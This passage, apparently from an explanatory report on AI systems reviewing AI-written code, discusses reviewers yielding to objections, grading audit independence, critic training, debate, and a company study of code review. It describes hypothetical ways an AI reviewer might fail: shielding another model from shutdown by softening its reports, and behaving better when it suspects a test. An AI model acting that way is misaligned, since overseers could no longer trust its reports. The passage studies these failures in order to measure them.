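A reviewer is sometimes right to reverse a verdict, since some objections are correct. Suppose a model has rejected 100 changes, 80 of them correctly, and the developers object to all 100. An ideal reviewer would withdraw the 20 mistaken rejections and keep the rest. If the model withdraws 15 of the mistaken rejections and 60 of the correct ones, it gives way 75 percent of the time whether or not the developer is right. A manager might take the fall in false alarms from 20 to 5 for progress, but 60 faulty changes get through.

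An experiment on whether reviewers yield to objections therefore needs both sound and baseless objections, as well as a measure of how often verdicts change without any objection. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort and got the same verdict every time, but with so small a sample, the true rate of change could be as high as 16 percent.

Even a producer that doesn't object can influence a reviewer, if the reviewer sees earlier conclusions. Song describes an earlier pilot in which one model did the work, a second verified it and a third directed the process. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. No other researchers have reviewed this pilot, and Song does not rely on it. In the main data, Claude did slightly better when it reviewed work in a fresh session than in the conversation that produced it, but the difference could be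 due to chance.

A company can reduce the opportunity for pressure by sending the disputed change and the developer's evidence, but not the argument, to a fresh copy of the reviewer. It could also require the developer to supply a test that shows the code working.

### Would a model protect another model?

Researchers can use scores to measure family preference, a model's bias toward models in its own family. Shielding would be a more specific behavior, in which a model withholds or softens a bad report because of what might happen to the other model. Researchers cannot detect shielding from scores alone, because shared errors and similar tastes also lead models to rate related models highly.

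A better experiment would give the reviewer the same evidence of misconduct twice and change only the consequences of reporting it. In one version the report goes into an archive, and in the other it leads the operator to shut down the reviewed model. If the reviewer reported 90 percent of the misconduct in the first version and 70 percent in the second, it would be reacting to the consequences, since the misconduct was equally easy to find in both.

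Even this gap would not prove loyalty, because the reviewer might have learned from human writing that serious consequences call for stronger evidence. A careful inspector might believe the same. Researchers could check by replacing the other model with a person who would lose a job, or with an ordinary program. Reluctance that appeared only when the producer was an AI model would point to loyalty much more strongly.

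A principal has reason to worry about a lenient reviewer whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing the reviewer with an unrelated model could help if the leniency comes from errors or tastes it shares with the model it reviews. If the reviewer is reacting to the consequences of its report, it would make more sense not to tell it what they are.

### Grading independence by its weakest part

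*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence in three respects and using the lowest grade as the overall grade. A simplified version of the grades follows.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What reviewer and producer share | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The producer reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The producer's own account |
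| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the AI provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the producer pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that nobody can later alter unnoticed |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays the reviewer | No model; fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Records from a secured system that also guards against invented entries |

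If a company won't disclose which models it uses, the audit can get at most a 1 for shared components. A regulator's own auditor who used the producer's model and relied on the producer's account would get a 0 overall, because a single weakness is enough for someone to obtain an undeserved clean report. Faked records, for example, can mislead even the most independent auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule with a mathematical model. In the model, if the records show a fault, the chance that an audit exposes it is the chance that the reviewer catches it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer reports it. This closely resembles the earlier formula for misses, *d* × *r*. For each of the 64 possible combinations of the three grades, they compared the lowest grade and the average with the audit's chance of exposing the kind of fault it handles worst. The lowest grade overstated that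 chance in 27 percent of the combinations, and the average overstated it in 92 percent.

An audit's lowest grade is less reliable for choosing between audits. In the model, an internal team with an unrelated AI reviewer and the best records gets a 1 overall because it belongs to the producer's organisation, yet it exposes at least 52 percent of the faults of every kind. An audit with a 2 in every respect gets a higher overall grade but exposes as few as 46 percent of the faults of some kinds. A 2 for shared components may be worth much more or less than a 2 for control.

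These results depend on the assumptions that an internal team reports 60 percent of the faults it catches and that a separate firm paid by the producer reports 90 percent. The 90 percent figure looks optimistic after Gujarat, where separate firms paid by the plants failed to report many breaches, though often because they had not taken the measurements. If the separate firm reported 50 percent, the audit with a 2 in every respect would expose only about 25 percent of some kinds of fault, half as many as the internal team.

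The lowest grade is therefore most useful as a warning about what an audit lacks. A buyer comparing two audits should look at all three grades. The proposal also needs a test on real audits with planted faults, which would replace the assumed figures with measured ones.

### Training models to find faults

Developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. A simple reward gives the critic one point for each fault that an independent check confirms and takes away *k* points for each false alarm. If the critic thinks a suspected fault is real with probability *p*, reporting it pays when

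*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

When *k* is 1, the critic reports any fault to which it assigns a probability above 50 percent. If a miss harms the principal ten times as much as a false alarm, *k* should be 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 9 percent, as in the worked example about complaints. But the reports would then include many suspected faults that are probably not real, and developers who have to investigate them all may start ignoring the reports.

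In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticize AI-written code (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted bugs in the code and then judged the model's criticisms. The model caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The critic's reward depends on whoever confirms the faults it reports. If the producer confirms them, the critic will learn to report only what the producer is willing to admit. A checker from the same model family as the critic may share its errors and confirm faults that do not exist. Planted faults avoid both problems because the principal already knows where they are, but the critic then earns reward only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

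Debate trains two models to argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Only the winner is rewarded, as with the opposed advocates in the earlier example. If one model claims that a 50,000-line program is safe, the judge could not check all of it, but could check a single line that the opponent says is dangerous.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could show the judges verified quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 percent. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information.

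These results suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can verify the decisive point. If the dispute turns on a calculation the judge cannot follow, the more persuasive side may win. Debate also does little to expose a fault that neither side notices, a real danger when both debaters are copies of one model. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies with much stronger ones, and it is unclear whether stronger debaters make a weak judge's task easier or harder.

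### People reviewing AI-written code

Some companies no longer have people review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies still use human reviewers but give them far more to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that becomes part of the product when merged. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

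The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

AI systems did most of the extra review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical human reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

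The target may have encouraged this. It rewarded merged changes and gave no credit for careful reading, so a developer who held up a colleague's work lowered the colleague's count and used time that could have raised her own. It is impossible to tell from the records whether this motive or the volume of changes was responsible. AI-written changes received about 9 percent more comments than other changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers did not approve them more readily.

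#### What the flat rates show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither rate measures how many faults got through. Looser review would tend to keep the merge rate up, and a revert requires someone to notice the fault.

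Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Its staff catch and revert 20 of the faulty changes, so the revert rate is 2 percent and 30 faulty changes remain. A year later the company merges 2,000 changes, 200 of them faulty. Staff now read less of the code, and they catch and revert only 40 of the faulty changes. The revert rate is still 2 percent, but 160 faulty changes remain.

Another figure from the company is less reassuring. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was producing 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no records of when each bug first appeared, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs they had never had time for or repairing new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to submit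 a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but this is weak evidence about faults that take longer to surface.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Models are much easier to test than people. The 810 reviews that Shen and colleagues analysed cost about $33, or 4 cents each. The tester in the earlier example had only 20 planted faults to find, too few for a precise estimate of her detection rate. A model could be tested on 1,000, and if it found 60 percent of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

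An experimenter can also show the same code to fresh copies of a model and change one detail, such as the author's name or the tone of an objection. Nobody can do this with a human auditor, who would remember the first version. A company could therefore measure how much its reviewer favours a particular producer, and retrain the reviewer if it finds a bias.

Every copy of an AI reviewer has the same blind spots, so a flaw in a popular model affects every company that uses it, while a careless human inspector affects only the factories she visits. Retraining the reviewer makes earlier tests out of date, so a company needs to repeat them with each new version. If the company retrains it on developers' complaints, it may undo what the tests achieved.

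Tests of an AI reviewer can mislead if the model recognises the problems. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fix for each problem from its description alone. It reproduced 67 percent of the changed lines that did not appear in the description, and all of them for 38 of 67 problems, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. When it seemed to draw on this memory in a review, it accepted 71 percent of the wrong changes, compared with 46 percent in its other reviews. Memory may not have caused the difference, since the problems may also have differed in difficulty.

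A model might also work harder when it suspects a test, as nursing home inspectors may do under observation. Planted faults are more convincing in private code that arrives through the usual channels. The company can compare the model's detection rate on these faults with its rate on real ones that customers or engineers find later. If the model caught 90 percent of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, either the planted faults were too easy or the model could recognize them.
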